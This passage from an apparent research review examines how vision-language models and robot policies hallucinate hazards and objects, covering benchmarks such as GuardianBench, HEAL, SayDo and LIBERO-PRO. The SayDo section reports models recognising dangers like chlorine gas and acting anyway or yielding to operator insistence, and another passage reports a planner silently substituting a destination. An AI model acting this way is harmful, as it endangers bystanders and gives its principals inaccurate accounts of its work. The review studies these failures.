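| Image, model writes a graph first | 76%, 11% | 68%, 15% | 60%, 7% |
| Correct graph, no image | 95%, 5% | 95%, 5% | 97%, 8% |
| Correct graph with hazard tags, no image | 97%, 15% | 98%, 7% | 99%, 28% |

Writing a graph helped the models find more hazards but also caused more false alarms. Giving the models correct graphs worked much better, which suggests that they have learned the safety rules but have trouble extracting the relevant facts from an image. However, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of text, because the correct graphs list only the key objects and so direct the model's attention to them.

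The hazard tags come closest to a test of association. They describe what could happen to an object, such as "flammable" or "breakable", without indicating whether anything has gone wrong. Adding them to the same graphs raised Mistral Medium 3's false-alarm rate from about 8% to 28%. But the tags appear in a field named "Hazard", so the wording suggests danger, much as a presupposition suggests that an object is present. A cleaner test would list the same properties under a neutral field name.

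Chakraborty and colleagues also report that GPT-5.2-Pro treated a laboratory as hazardous because it contained a biohazard waste bin, although only improper storage of the waste would be a hazard. A learned link between an object and danger would produce this kind of error, but this is a single example.

They also trained small models to write a scene graph before answering and to attend to the relevant part of the image. Qwen3.5-2B then flagged 69% of the hazards in the synthetic test images, up from 22%, and 98% of its warnings were right. On 21 real photographs, it found 7 of the 13 hazards, up from 1, and gave no false alarms. Only eight of those photographs were safe, which is too few to estimate its false-alarm rate reliably.

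### Household robots

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a VLM watching a household robot can warn before the robot does harm. It uses 438 videos of unsafe actions, such as putting a sealed container in a microwave, made with a simulator and a video generator. Every video contains a hazard, so the test can't measure specificity, the share of safe videos in which a model gives no warning. The researchers call a warning an overreaction if it comes before the first visible sign of danger.

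By this measure, Claude Opus 4.1 warned too early in 67% of the videos, InternVL3.5-8B in 54% and GPT-5.1 in 38%. GPT-5.1 also missed the danger in 29%. Some of the early warnings may have been reasonable, because the prompt asked the models to predict danger. The people who labelled the videos also disagreed by an average of 1.1 seconds about when the danger began.

The error analysis has four other categories: badly formatted answers, late warnings, failure to mention a key object, and failure to predict what the objects would do. In videos of hidden dangers, Qwen3-VL-30B made the last error 45.6% of the time. None of the categories identifies errors caused by co-occurrence. If a model warns as soon as a robot approaches a stove, the warning may come from an association between stoves and burns or from a prediction that the robot's path is risky. Videos in which the robot uses the stove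 safely would help to distinguish these two causes.

### One scene, two instructions

*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the image fixed and changes the instruction. One image shows a living room with a candle, a coffee table and curtains by the window. Lighting the candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could set fire to the curtains. The benchmark has 1,512 pairs of instructions like these, and for each pair a model must approve the safe instruction and reject the dangerous one.

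The researchers tested 16 models but left three Google models out of the averages because related models had helped to generate the test. On average, the other 13 got both answers right in 24.1% of the pairs, gave the same verdict twice (usually "safe") in 70.0%, and got both answers wrong in 5.9%. They rejected an average of 30.1% of the unsafe instructions and approved 88.1% of the safe ones. GPT-5.2 rejected 16.8% of the unsafe ones. On 50 pairs based on real photographs, all 16 models were included, and they got both answers right in an average of 49.4%.

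How often a model over-warns can vary between tests. In the test by Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-72B flagged 90% of the emergencies and wrongly flagged about 48% of the safe scenes. In GuardianBench, it flagged 28% of the unsafe instructions and wrongly flagged 9% of the safe ones. The tests use different questions and different images, and either could explain the gap.

GuardianBench shows that the instruction often fails to change the verdict, but it doesn't show why. The researchers chose scenes that look safe before anyone acts, so a model might have learned to associate tidy living rooms with safety. It might also have overlooked the curtains, or it might tend to approve requests. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read the models' explanations, and in 78% of the missed hazards the first error was not mentioning the decisive part of the scene. This fits an oversight better than a tendency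 to approve, although a model's explanation is an imperfect guide to what caused its answer. Erasing the curtains would be a useful control, because the windowsill instruction should then be safe.

### Traffic

A self-driving car that detects a pedestrian who isn't there could brake unnecessarily. In *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, Long, Guo and colleagues (2025) had three small vision-language models each write ten descriptions of each of 300 images from nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from cars. GPT-4o checked the sentences against the images and the labels for vehicles, pedestrians and other objects.

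The selection method picked a description without false details 87% of the time, a reported 19% improvement over no selection. This implies that about 27% to 32% of the unselected descriptions contained a false detail, depending on whether the improvement is relative or in percentage points. The false details include absent pedestrians but also errors such as describing a stopped vehicle as moving, so this range is only an upper limit on the share of descriptions that mention absent pedestrians, signals or vehicles.

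The researchers deliberately made errors more likely by using small models and shrinking the images to about a quarter of their width. A model might add a pedestrian because the scene has a crossing, or because a blurred post looks like a person, and the test does not distinguish these causes.

Bad weather and dirty lenses could strengthen the influence of any prior by weakening the visual evidence. DriveBench, an earlier benchmark cited in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026), found that VLMs rely considerably on language priors when the image is degraded. The 2026 paper's own test added glare, fog, blur or obstructions to driving images. On questions about nuScenes scenes, glare reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its published calibration error implies that its average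 confidence stayed at about 92% to 93%. However, the questions also cover counting and comparison, so the drop in accuracy does not measure hallucinated objects.

Neither study links a hallucinated object to a real car's braking. A car that brakes for no visible reason may have misread a shadow or a radar echo, so reports of sudden braking are not evidence of co-occurrence errors.

### When a warning justifies stopping

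Suppose a monitor warns that a robot is about to hurt someone, and the robot can either stop or carry on. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C_false the cost of a needless stop, and C_miss the cost of carrying on when the danger is real. If stopping always prevents the harm, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of carrying on is p × C_miss. Stopping is better when:

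p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Solving for p gives:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the robot should stop whenever the probability that the danger is real exceeds 1%. This rule needs a realistic probability, so it can't use the confidence score of a model that is 93% confident but right 30% of the time without correcting it first.

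The value of p also depends on how common hazards are. Suppose 5% of scenes are hazardous, and the monitor has a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 11%, close to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results on unedited construction photographs. Out of 1,000 scenes:

- 50 are hazardous, and the monitor flags 46.5 of them on average.
- 950 are safe, and the monitor flags 845.5 of them.

Only 46.5 of the 892 warnings are right, so a warning raises the probability of danger from 5% to 5.2%. When the monitor gives no warning, the probability falls to 3.2%, because 3.5 of the 108 unflagged scenes are hazardous.

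Such a monitor is useful only if its output can change what the robot should do. This requires the threshold for stopping to lie between 3.2% and 5.2%, which means a missed danger must be about 18 to 30 times as bad as a needless stop. If a missed danger is less serious than that, the robot should carry on despite a warning, and if it is more serious, the robot should stop even without one.

With the same sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, a warning would raise the probability of danger to 33%.

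### Whether to tolerate false alarms

The best argument for tolerating false alarms is that a needless stop may waste a few seconds, while a missed danger may kill someone. A monitor that often gives false alarms can also be useful if it rarely misses a hazard. GPT-4o flagged 98% of the emergencies in Choi and colleagues' test and correctly judged about 46% of the safe scenes to be safe. If it did equally well where 5% of scenes are hazardous, a warning would raise the probability of danger only to about 9%, but the absence of a warning would lower it to 0.2%. People could then concentrate on the flagged scenes, a little over half of the total.

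A second check can also remove some false alarms. Pu and colleagues used a fast model to monitor the robot and a slower one to examine uncertain cases. Compared with the fast model alone, using both models reduced premature warnings from 45% to 25% of videos and raised misses only from 30% to 32%.

The main objection to a low warning threshold is that people stop responding to alarms that are usually false. If staff ignore four out of five warnings, a monitor that detects 93% of hazards will protect people from only about 19% of them. A threshold chosen by counting only the seconds lost to false alarms will therefore be too low, because false alarms also lead people to ignore real warnings later.

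Choi and colleagues cite costs of $1,000 to $2,500 for each response to a false alarm, and more than $1 billion a year in the United States. These figures are for false alarms in general, not for errors by vision-language models. Choi and colleagues also mention firefighters in New York and Seoul who responded to videos of fireplaces in 2023. Pu and colleagues argue that models that warn too early are impractical for industrial use because frequent false stops would cost too much.

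Stopping or dodging can also be dangerous. A car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind, and a robot that jerks away from an imagined hazard may spill the hot pan it is carrying. Engineers cannot assume that a robot will move in a safe direction. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) tested three VLAs on videos of developing hazards, and in most cases the usual first response was to move towards the danger. Because the videos were recorded, the models could not see the effects of their movements and adjust.

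Different responses therefore need different thresholds. Suppose that missing a real danger does 100 units of harm, slowing down needlessly does 1 and swerving needlessly does 20. If either response would prevent the harm, slowing down is worthwhile when the probability that the danger is real exceeds about 1%. If swerving is the only option, it is worthwhile above about 17%.

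## How a false object enters a robot's plan

A false hazard usually makes a robot stop, whereas a false object can give it something to do. Suppose someone asks a household robot to clean some dirty knives in a kitchen with a sink, a row of cupboards and no dishwasher. In a modular robot, which has a separate planner and controller, the error could develop like this:

1. The VLM adds a closed dishwasher to its description of the scene, because most kitchens like this one have a dishwasher.
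2. The planner, usually a language model, treats the dishwasher like every other item on the list. It writes the goal that the knives should be inside the dishwasher and that the dishwasher should be on.
3. The controller looks for the dishwasher's door. If it settles on a cupboard door, the robot puts the knives in the cupboard and searches for a start button.

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a robot leaves knives in an empty cabinet or presses buttons on a bare wall.

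The dishwasher can also enter at the second step. Even with an accurate scene description, the planner may add a dishwasher because the user mentioned one or the task suggests one. Unlike a VLA, a modular robot lists the objects it is about to use, so software can check them before the robot acts.

### Where a check could stop the error

In a hypothetical example, robots have to clean the knives in 1,000 kitchens, none of which has a dishwasher. The VLM lists a dishwasher in 10% of the kitchens, and the planner uses a listed dishwasher 80% of the time, which gives 80 false goals. In the other 900 kitchens, the planner adds an unlisted dishwasher 5% of the time, which gives 45 more false goals.

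| Check before the robot moves | False goals that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 125 |
| Compare the goal with the scene description | 80 |
| Compare, then look for the dishwasher with a separate detector that is wrong 20% of the time | 16 |
| Compare, then ask the same VLM again, which repeats its error 90% of the time | 72 |

Comparing the goal with the scene description removes every dishwasher that the planner added, but none that the VLM added, because those are already in the description. Catching the VLM's errors requires observing the kitchen again, which helps much more with a system that makes different mistakes from the VLM.

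*Interleaved LLM and Motion Planning for Generalized Multi-Object Collection* (2025) uses the first kind of check. Its software rejects any step that involves an object, piece of furniture or room missing from the scene graph, and the language model rewrites the plan until it passes. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) shows why software should enforce such rules. The system sent 9 of 35 faulty steps to the robots when the planner only had the valid actions and places in its prompt, but none when the same plans went through a fixed software check.

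*Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (Sim, Da Mota Bruno and Hagiwara, 2026) reports a test in which a Toyota service robot received ten valid plans and completed six. In one failure, the detector missed a bottle that was where the plan expected it, and the robot stalled before grasping. This kind of check at the controller would stop a robot from grasping at an absent bottle, but it can also block tasks that the robot could have completed.

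Detectors also report objects that are not there. In *Decide Before You Move* (2026), simulated robots searched for objects in 600 episodes, and in 72 of them the robot stopped at something it had mistaken for the target. In *MarvisNav* (2026), false detections caused 58% to 65% of the failures on three benchmarks. They also caused 15 of a physical robot's 36 failures in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026). These counts do not separate errors caused by lookalikes from errors caused by the setting, so the share due to co-occurrence is unknown.

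### Giving the planner a probability

The planner could receive a probability instead of the word "dishwasher". In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026), a VLM labels each statement about the scene "true", "false" or, if the image isn't enough to decide, "null". The method turns the model's scores for "true" and "false" into a probability, or uses 50% if "null" scores highest. The planner then takes the most likely versions of the scene until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and looks for a plan that works in all of them. For example, washing the knives in the sink works with or without a dishwasher. In simulated homes, this method completed more tasks than treating the VLM's answers as facts.

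The method can still count a co-occurrence prior repeatedly, as frame-by-frame voting does. After each new image, it multiplies the current odds by the odds from the VLM's latest answer. If it starts at even odds and the VLM gives a dishwasher a probability of 54% (odds of about 7 to 6) in each of ten similar views, the odds rise to (7/6)¹⁰, or about 4.7 to 1, which is a probability of 82%. Azran and colleagues also warn that a VLM's probabilities may be unreliable for objects outside the image.

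Errors also accumulate over a plan. *ViPlan* (2025) found that most models did well on single facts about a simulated world of blocks, but that their success fell quickly on tasks that required many correct answers. If a plan depends on ten facts, each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time.

### Tasks that do not fit the scene

HEAL tests the planner. Chakraborty and colleagues gave 12 language models an instruction and a text list of the objects in a scene, with each object's current and possible states. The models had to write goals of two kinds, either that an object should be in a certain state or that two objects should be in a certain relation. The tasks came from VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, two simulators of household activities. The researchers wrote 2,574 modified prompts, using four changes:

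- Added distractor: the instruction mentions an extra object that the scene lacks. For example, it tells a robot shelving books not to bump into the printer.
- Removed object: the scene list loses something the task needs.
- Synonym: the list calls a bucket a "pail", and the model makes an error if it writes "bucket".
- Complete mismatch: the list comes from an unrelated scene, so a robot might have to put soap into a washing machine in a room with only a table and a plate.

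The table shows the share of objects in the models' goals that were not on the list, for tasks in VirtualHome.

| Model | Unchanged | Distractor | Removed object | Synonym | Complete mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 16.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% |
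| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |

Complete mismatch caused the most errors in five of these six models. The exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worst with synonyms. A "bucket" listed as a "pail" is a real object, but the error would still matter to a controller that matches names exactly.

The percentage of false objects depends on how many objects a model mentions. A model that often returns an empty plan mentions few objects, so a few false ones can make up a large share. Under complete mismatch in BEHAVIOR, 45.0% of the objects in Llama-3.3-70B's goals were false, but the model mentioned only 12.8% of the missing objects. In VirtualHome, 37.6% of the objects in its goals were false, and it mentioned 60.1% of the missing ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned 20.1% of the missing objects, although only 6.0% of the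 objects in its goals were false.

Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. Under complete mismatch in VirtualHome, Gemini 2.5 Flash's hallucination rate was 36.0% with reasoning and 18.4% without it. Reasoning did reduce its errors with distractors and synonyms. The written reasoning of two smaller models suggests how reasoning can increase hallucination. They wrote that the washing machine was not on the list but that the task implied one, and they raised the option of adding it.

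### Instructions, tasks and co-occurrence

HEAL provides more direct evidence of instructions overriding the scene than of visual co-occurrence errors. In the main test, the models received no images, and many instructions named the missing object as if it were present. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a VLM shown a sink will hallucinate a dishwasher.

Some VirtualHome tasks are closer to examples of co-occurrence. Writing an email requires a computer and a keyboard, even if the instruction doesn't name them, and a planner may add them based on what it has learned about emails. Chakraborty and colleagues think such omissions help explain why the models hallucinated more objects in VirtualHome than in BEHAVIOR, where the instructions spell out most steps.

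They also attribute one of their examples to a strong co-occurrence bias. When they removed both the soap and the washing machine from a laundry task, models tended to invent the washing machine but not the soap. Soap goes with laundry too, so co-occurrence alone would not explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that the task is impossible without the machine, and the researchers observe that removing central objects causes more errors than removing minor ones. A better test would use an instruction that names no appliance and vary only whether the list contains objects usually found with a dishwasher.

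### Feedback and images

Chakraborty and colleagues also let three small models correct their goals after receiving feedback, and tested two kinds of message. One said only that the answer was inconsistent with the scene, while the other named the objects that were not there. The table shows the share of missing objects that the models still mentioned in VirtualHome.

| Model and change | No feedback | General message | Objects named |
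|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, distractor | 61% | 46% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, distractor | 81% | 65% | 5% |
| Qwen-14B, distractor | 73% | 48% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B, complete mismatch | 66% | 59% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B, complete mismatch | 67% | 61% | 35% |
| Qwen-14B, complete mismatch | 71% | 55% | 42% |

Naming the missing objects almost eliminated the distractors, probably because a model can drop the printer and still shelve the books. Under complete mismatch, removing the false objects leaves nothing to plan, and the models kept many of them even after being told they were absent. Software that can name the missing objects can also block the plan, which is safer than relying on the model to fix it.

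Adding a picture of the scene to the text list helped somewhat. The researchers gave three small VLMs the distractor prompts with the picture, the list or both. The models mentioned 32% to 47% of the distractors with the picture alone, 30% to 41% with the list alone, and 24% to 36% with both. The researchers did not try images with the other three changes, which would have required altering the simulated rooms.

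### Plans that use the wrong real object

A plan can contain only real objects and still be wrong. Told to turn on a washing machine when the object list contained a bathroom and a shower, a model set the goal of turning on the shower. A check for invented objects would let this plan through, although a running shower could soak or scald someone. Asked to pick up and stroke a cat, a model wrote that there was no cat and that the goal was impossible, then switched to picking up some clothes.

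The correct response to a complete mismatch is to refuse or return an empty plan. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 74% of its answers without false objects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 66%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 43% and Llama-3.3-70B in 19%. When only one needed object was missing, rates across the five models tested ranged from 3% to 20%, though a partial plan can sometimes be reasonable there. Chakraborty and colleagues do not count how many of the substitutions would be dangerous.

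Giving a planner more information about the scene can make it more likely to substitute a real object or place for a missing one. *Physical Agentic AI* describes a request to carry a red cube to a rooftop helipad that did not exist. With little information, the planner invented an action or kept the helipad as the destination, and a name check could catch either error. With the full list of valid places, it sent the cube to a real drop-off point without reporting the change. A system that rejects each plan until all its objects are on the list may encourage substitution, because that is one way to pass. The system also needs to check that the plan still does what the user asked, and to be able to stop and report that a requested object or place is missing.

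### Newer models and real photographs

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,250 photographs from robotics and first-person datasets, each with an instruction that named an absent object, such as a rubber duck. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined or asked for clarification in 75% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 59% and GPT-5.4 in 10%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed for robots, did so in 32%. Reasoning again made the results worse. GPT-5.4 Mini declined 12.7% of the instructions without reasoning and 4.6% with the most reasoning.

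The researchers chose absent objects that would be surprising in each scene, so a co-occurrence prior should have helped the models reject the instructions. The failures are therefore better evidence that the models defer to the user than that they rely on co-occurrence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have had an advantage because it described the photographs and proposed the absent objects.

Some of the failures may also be sensible behaviour. Across all types of faulty instruction, GPT-5.4 invented a target in 430 cases and proposed to search for one in 287. Searching is reasonable when a photograph shows only part of a room, as long as the robot stops if it finds nothing.

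Telling the models in the prompt when to decline raised their rate of correct refusals on 1,000 faulty instructions of various types from 18% to 91% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15% to 88% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But the benchmark contained only instructions that the models should decline, so these figures do not show whether the prompt also made them refuse ordinary requests.

### Noticing a danger and acting anyway

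A planner can also recognise a problem and proceed anyway. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six current VLMs on eleven laboratory and household tasks in which an ordinary instruction conflicts with something in the scene. In one, the robot has to clear a knife off a chopping board, but the only free space is a child's toy box. Each task has six versions, ranging from a chat about an imaginary robot to closed-loop control of a simulated arm, where the model issues one command at a time and sees the result. If a model declines, the operator insists up to three times.

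The table shows how often each model took the dangerous action in the first chat version and in the simulator. The last two columns combine results from the simulator and a text-only control loop. They show how often the model had flagged the hazard before taking the dangerous action, and how often it failed to complete a harmless version of the task.

| Model | Dangerous action, chat | Dangerous action, simulator | Hazard flagged first | Harmless task not completed |
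|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% | 72% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% | 53% | 9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25% | 23% | 98% | 12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1% | 1% | 1 of 11 cases | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 0% | 0 of 8 cases | 28% |

The three open models, at the top of the table, were far more dangerous when they controlled the arm than in chat, while the three closed models showed no such increase. A good answer in chat is therefore weak evidence that a model will control a robot safely.

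SayDo separates noticing a hazard from acting by using a classifier to read what the model wrote before the dangerous action. Across all six versions, the model had already identified the hazard in 73% of the dangerous episodes. For instance, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote that mixing bleach with hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, then poured anyway and mentioned the gas in its report, so better perception would not have prevented the action.

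Alt concludes that the failures are mostly not perceptual, but the evidence is weaker for closed-loop control, where models flagged the hazard in 55% of the dangerous episodes and showed no sign of noticing it in 32%. In some of that 32%, the model may have failed to see or understand the scene, or it may have noticed the hazard without writing it down. The GPT models' figures mean little because their reasoning is mostly hidden. The classifier also examined only dangerous episodes, so the results do not show how often noticing a hazard led a model to stop.

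Insistence caused many of the failures. In closed-loop control, models that had first declined an instruction followed it after insistence in 22% of cases, compared with 10% in chat. Claude Fable 5.2 acted on the original instruction in only 2 of 220 closed-loop episodes, but it complied after insistence in 54 more. The GPT models never complied after first declining.

### A mug that is only a picture

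One SayDo task tests whether a robot acts on an object that is not there. The user asks for a mug, but the only mug is a picture on a monitor, and grasping it would damage the screen. Models tried to pick it up in none of the 60 episodes of the first chat version, 50 of 60 with text-only control, and 30 of 60 in the simulator.

The text-only figure mainly reflects an ambiguous scene description, which placed the mug "on the screen". Most models interpreted this as a real mug standing on the monitor. With camera images, the closed models identified the mug as a picture, so most of the simulator failures presumably came from the open models.

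Two other versions help explain those failures. When a real mug stood in front of the monitor, every model picked it up in every episode. When a real mug stood beside the picture, models in the simulator went for the picture in only 3 of 60 episodes. This suggests that they may have been able to tell a real mug from a picture, and tried to grasp the picture because the user wanted a mug and there was no other. The real mug may also have been easier to reach. In either case, the error comes from the picture and the instruction rather than from co-occurrence. *MarvisNav* addresses the problem of pictures by instructing its model not to count an object seen only in a painting, in a photograph or on a screen.

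### Safe versions of the same tasks

Ten of the SayDo tasks have a version with a safe way to do what the user wants, such as a clear strip of worktop for the knife. Models took the safe option in 55% of the episodes that required a single answer and in 29% of those with closed-loop control. Claude Fable 5.2 did best under closed-loop control, at 53%. The GPT models declined or asked a question in 84% of these episodes, so their low rate of dangerous actions came partly from acting less often.

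The results from the harmless versions support the same conclusion, although some caution is reasonable. In many of the tasks they left unfinished, the GPT models had to dispose of harmless laboratory liquids and stopped to ask which waste container to use. Across all models, 37% of the unfinished harmless tasks under closed-loop control ended after a robot command failed, so the simulator was partly responsible.

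The knife task also suggests how a false object can make models look safer in a chat test. Models put the knife in the toy box in 4 of 240 single-answer episodes and in 69 of 120 closed-loop ones. Alt notes that some single answers put the knife in a safe place that was not in the scene, such as a knife block. This may be a co-occurrence error, since kitchens often have knife blocks. Nothing executes these answers, so a judge could accept the invented block as safe, while a robot in the simulator would have to find it. This may explain part of the gap, but Alt does not report how many answers relied on invented places.

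## Robot policies that act on objects that are not there

The planners in *HEAL* produced written goals that included washing machines that were not in the scene, and software could detect these errors by checking the goals. A VLA writes no such goal, but it can still reach for a kettle that is not there because it has learned which movement goes with a kitchen or with the words "pick up the kettle".

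Engineers train most VLAs to imitate demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the same task many times in nearly the same scene. If the kettle always stands to the left of the stove, a model that reaches to the left of the stove matches the demonstrations as well as one that looks for the kettle. The result can be a scene shortcut, which is a robot policy's habit of performing the movement that a familiar scene suggests, whatever the instruction says or the scene now contains. (A policy is the trained model that chooses the robot's movements.)

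A scene shortcut resembles an object co-occurrence prior. Both are learned from things that occurred together in training, both usually give the right result in familiar surroundings, and both can cause an error when the kettle is gone but the stove is still there. But a policy with a scene shortcut has learned to link the scene with a movement to a place, and it need not represent a kettle at all. The shortcut is also tied to particular scenes, so a robot that has learned to reach to the left of one stove may do nothing useful in a kitchen it has never seen, while a VLM with a co-occurrence prior may report a kettle in any kitchen.

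### Doing the task without the instruction

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use Bayes' rule to show when a policy can ignore its instruction:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

Here a is the movement, v the camera images and ℓ the instruction. The term p(a | v) is the probability of the movement given the scene alone, and the fraction adjusts it for the instruction. Suppose a scene appeared in training with ten different instructions, equally often, and each called for a different movement. Each movement then has a 10% probability given the scene alone. For the movement that fits the instruction, the fraction is 1/0.1 = 10, which raises its probability to 100%. If the scene always appeared with the same instruction, the numerator and denominator are both 1, so the instruction does not change the probability.

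To see how much this matters, the researchers trained a policy on images alone and compared it with one that also received instructions. On 24 simulated household tasks, the policy without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time and the other 47.8%. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that VLA developers widely use for testing:

| LIBERO suite | Images only | Images and instruction |
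|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

Each scene goes with one task in the first three suites, but with many tasks in Goal. The 9.8% score on Goal is about what a policy would get by guessing among the suite's ten tasks.

These results show that a policy can pass much of LIBERO without instructions, but not that a policy trained with instructions ignores them. The 97.4% on Goal shows that such a policy learns to use them when it has to. Lian and colleagues also trained policies on recordings of real robots and tested them in simulated scenes that looked different. The images-only policy almost never succeeded, while the standard version succeeded 55.2% of the time. This fits a shortcut that depends on familiar scenes, although any policy without an instruction has to guess the task in an unfamiliar scene. The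 researchers use the same formula to train policies that depend more on the instruction.

### Removing, replacing and moving the target

LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions. *LIBERO-PRO* changes one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table shows the average success rates of two VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence on the Object suite, where the robot has to put a named grocery item in a basket.

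| Change | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Appearance of the objects | 94% | 98% |
| Wording of the instruction | 90% | 96% |
| Surroundings | 29% | 73% |
| Positions of the objects | 0% | 17% |
| A different task | 0% | 1% |

OpenVLA, the third model, scored 98% with reworded instructions and 0% with each of the last three changes.

The high scores for reworded instructions are weak evidence that the robot follows instructions. When the researchers replaced the instruction to pick up the salad dressing with meaningless letters, the arm made the same movements and put the dressing in the basket. When they put alphabet soup where the dressing usually stood, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the target object, the arm followed nearly the same path and grasped where the object usually stood.

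In the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time after the objects had moved, but its results varied widely between tasks. It scored 94%, 98% and 88% on three tasks and zero on at least five others, so the average depends heavily on which objects the researchers moved and where they put them.

*LIBERO-PRO* attributes the failures to rote memorisation. For the case where the target object was removed, it gives only example runs and does not count how often the arm grasped at the empty place. The test is also a little unfair, because the policy has to output some movement and its training demonstrations never covered what to do when the target is missing.

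The same research group repeated the observation in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) but conceded that it does not by itself establish memorisation. This larger benchmark tested 17 policies on eight tasks, with 22 kinds of change made before the robot started and 20 made while it was working. The policies' success rates ranged from 64% to 99% on the unchanged tasks and from 34% to 71% when the scene was changed before the start. Changes during the task lowered success by an average of 26.5 percentage points. Even recent policies cope poorly with changed scenes. However, every change left the task possible, so the figures do not show how often a policy grasps at an object that has been removed.

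### Where the gripper first closes

A robot can fail to pick up a moved object by reaching for its old position, or by finding the object and then dropping it. To distinguish these failures, *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded where the gripper first closed, testing six vision-language-action models (VLAs) on five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite.

In the first test, the requested object swapped places with another object and the instruction stayed the same. Five of the models first closed the gripper at the requested object's old place in 796 of 800 episodes, and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, first closed it at the old place in 121 of 200 episodes, on the requested object in 42 and elsewhere in 37. In 14 of those 42, the object had moved to a spot where other tasks' targets usually stand, so a learned motion alone could have taken the arm there.

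This test does not show whether the scene or the instruction sent the arm back, because both point to the old place. In the second test, the researchers kept a familiar scene but asked for a different object in it. For example, the robot might be placed in the scene from the soup task and told to fetch the butter, which stood somewhere else in the butter demonstrations. If the arm follows the scene, it will go to the soup. If it has learned a fixed place for the word "butter", it will go to where the butter stood in those demonstrations. It will go to the butter itself only if the current image guides it. The table shows how many episodes ended each way.

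| Model | Episodes | Scene's usual target | Requested object's usual place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three models mostly followed a scene shortcut. The other three responded to the instruction, but mostly by going to a location they had learned to link with the object's name. Zhang and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut. It differs from a presupposition because the requested object is on the table and the instruction is correct.

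In both tests, another object stood at the old place, so the arms usually closed on a real object of the wrong kind. In a further test on the Goal suite, the researchers moved three objects and left their old places empty. π0.5 first closed its gripper on the moved object in every episode when the object had moved less than 20 cm, in 55% at 20 to 30 cm, and in 24% beyond that. For π0, the figures were 42.5%, zero and zero. These policies can adjust a familiar movement slightly but seldom replace it with a new one. The figures count only successful reaches, so they do not show how many of the other episodes ended with a grasp at the empty place.

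### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

π0.5 may fail to find the moved object, or it may find it and go to the old place anyway. Zhang and colleagues first looked at the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input draws on the others. In π0.5, the words naming an object gave a moved object 6.4 times as much attention as an average part of the image. In the four other models measured, the figure was between 0.8 and 1.5.

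Attention alone does not show that the model uses this information, so the researchers blocked parts of the network. An instruction can reach the arm by two routes in π0.5. On the first, the parts of the model that represent the image read the instruction, and the part that generates movements then reads them. On the second, the movement generator reads the instruction directly. The researchers blocked each route in the swapped scenes and counted first closes on the requested object, leaving out those that habit could explain:

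| Route blocked | Reaches in 200 episodes |
|---|---|
| Neither | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |
| Both | 4 |

π0.5 uses the image to find the object, but the direct route often pulls the arm back to the remembered place. Blocking that route changed where the arm went, which is stronger evidence than the distance probe in Zhou's excavator study. The route is only part of the explanation, since the arm still missed the object in most episodes after it was blocked. Blocking it did almost no harm in the original scenes, where π0.5 reached its target in 199 of 200 episodes. In those scenes the visible object is at the remembered place, so ordinary tests do not expose the shortcut.

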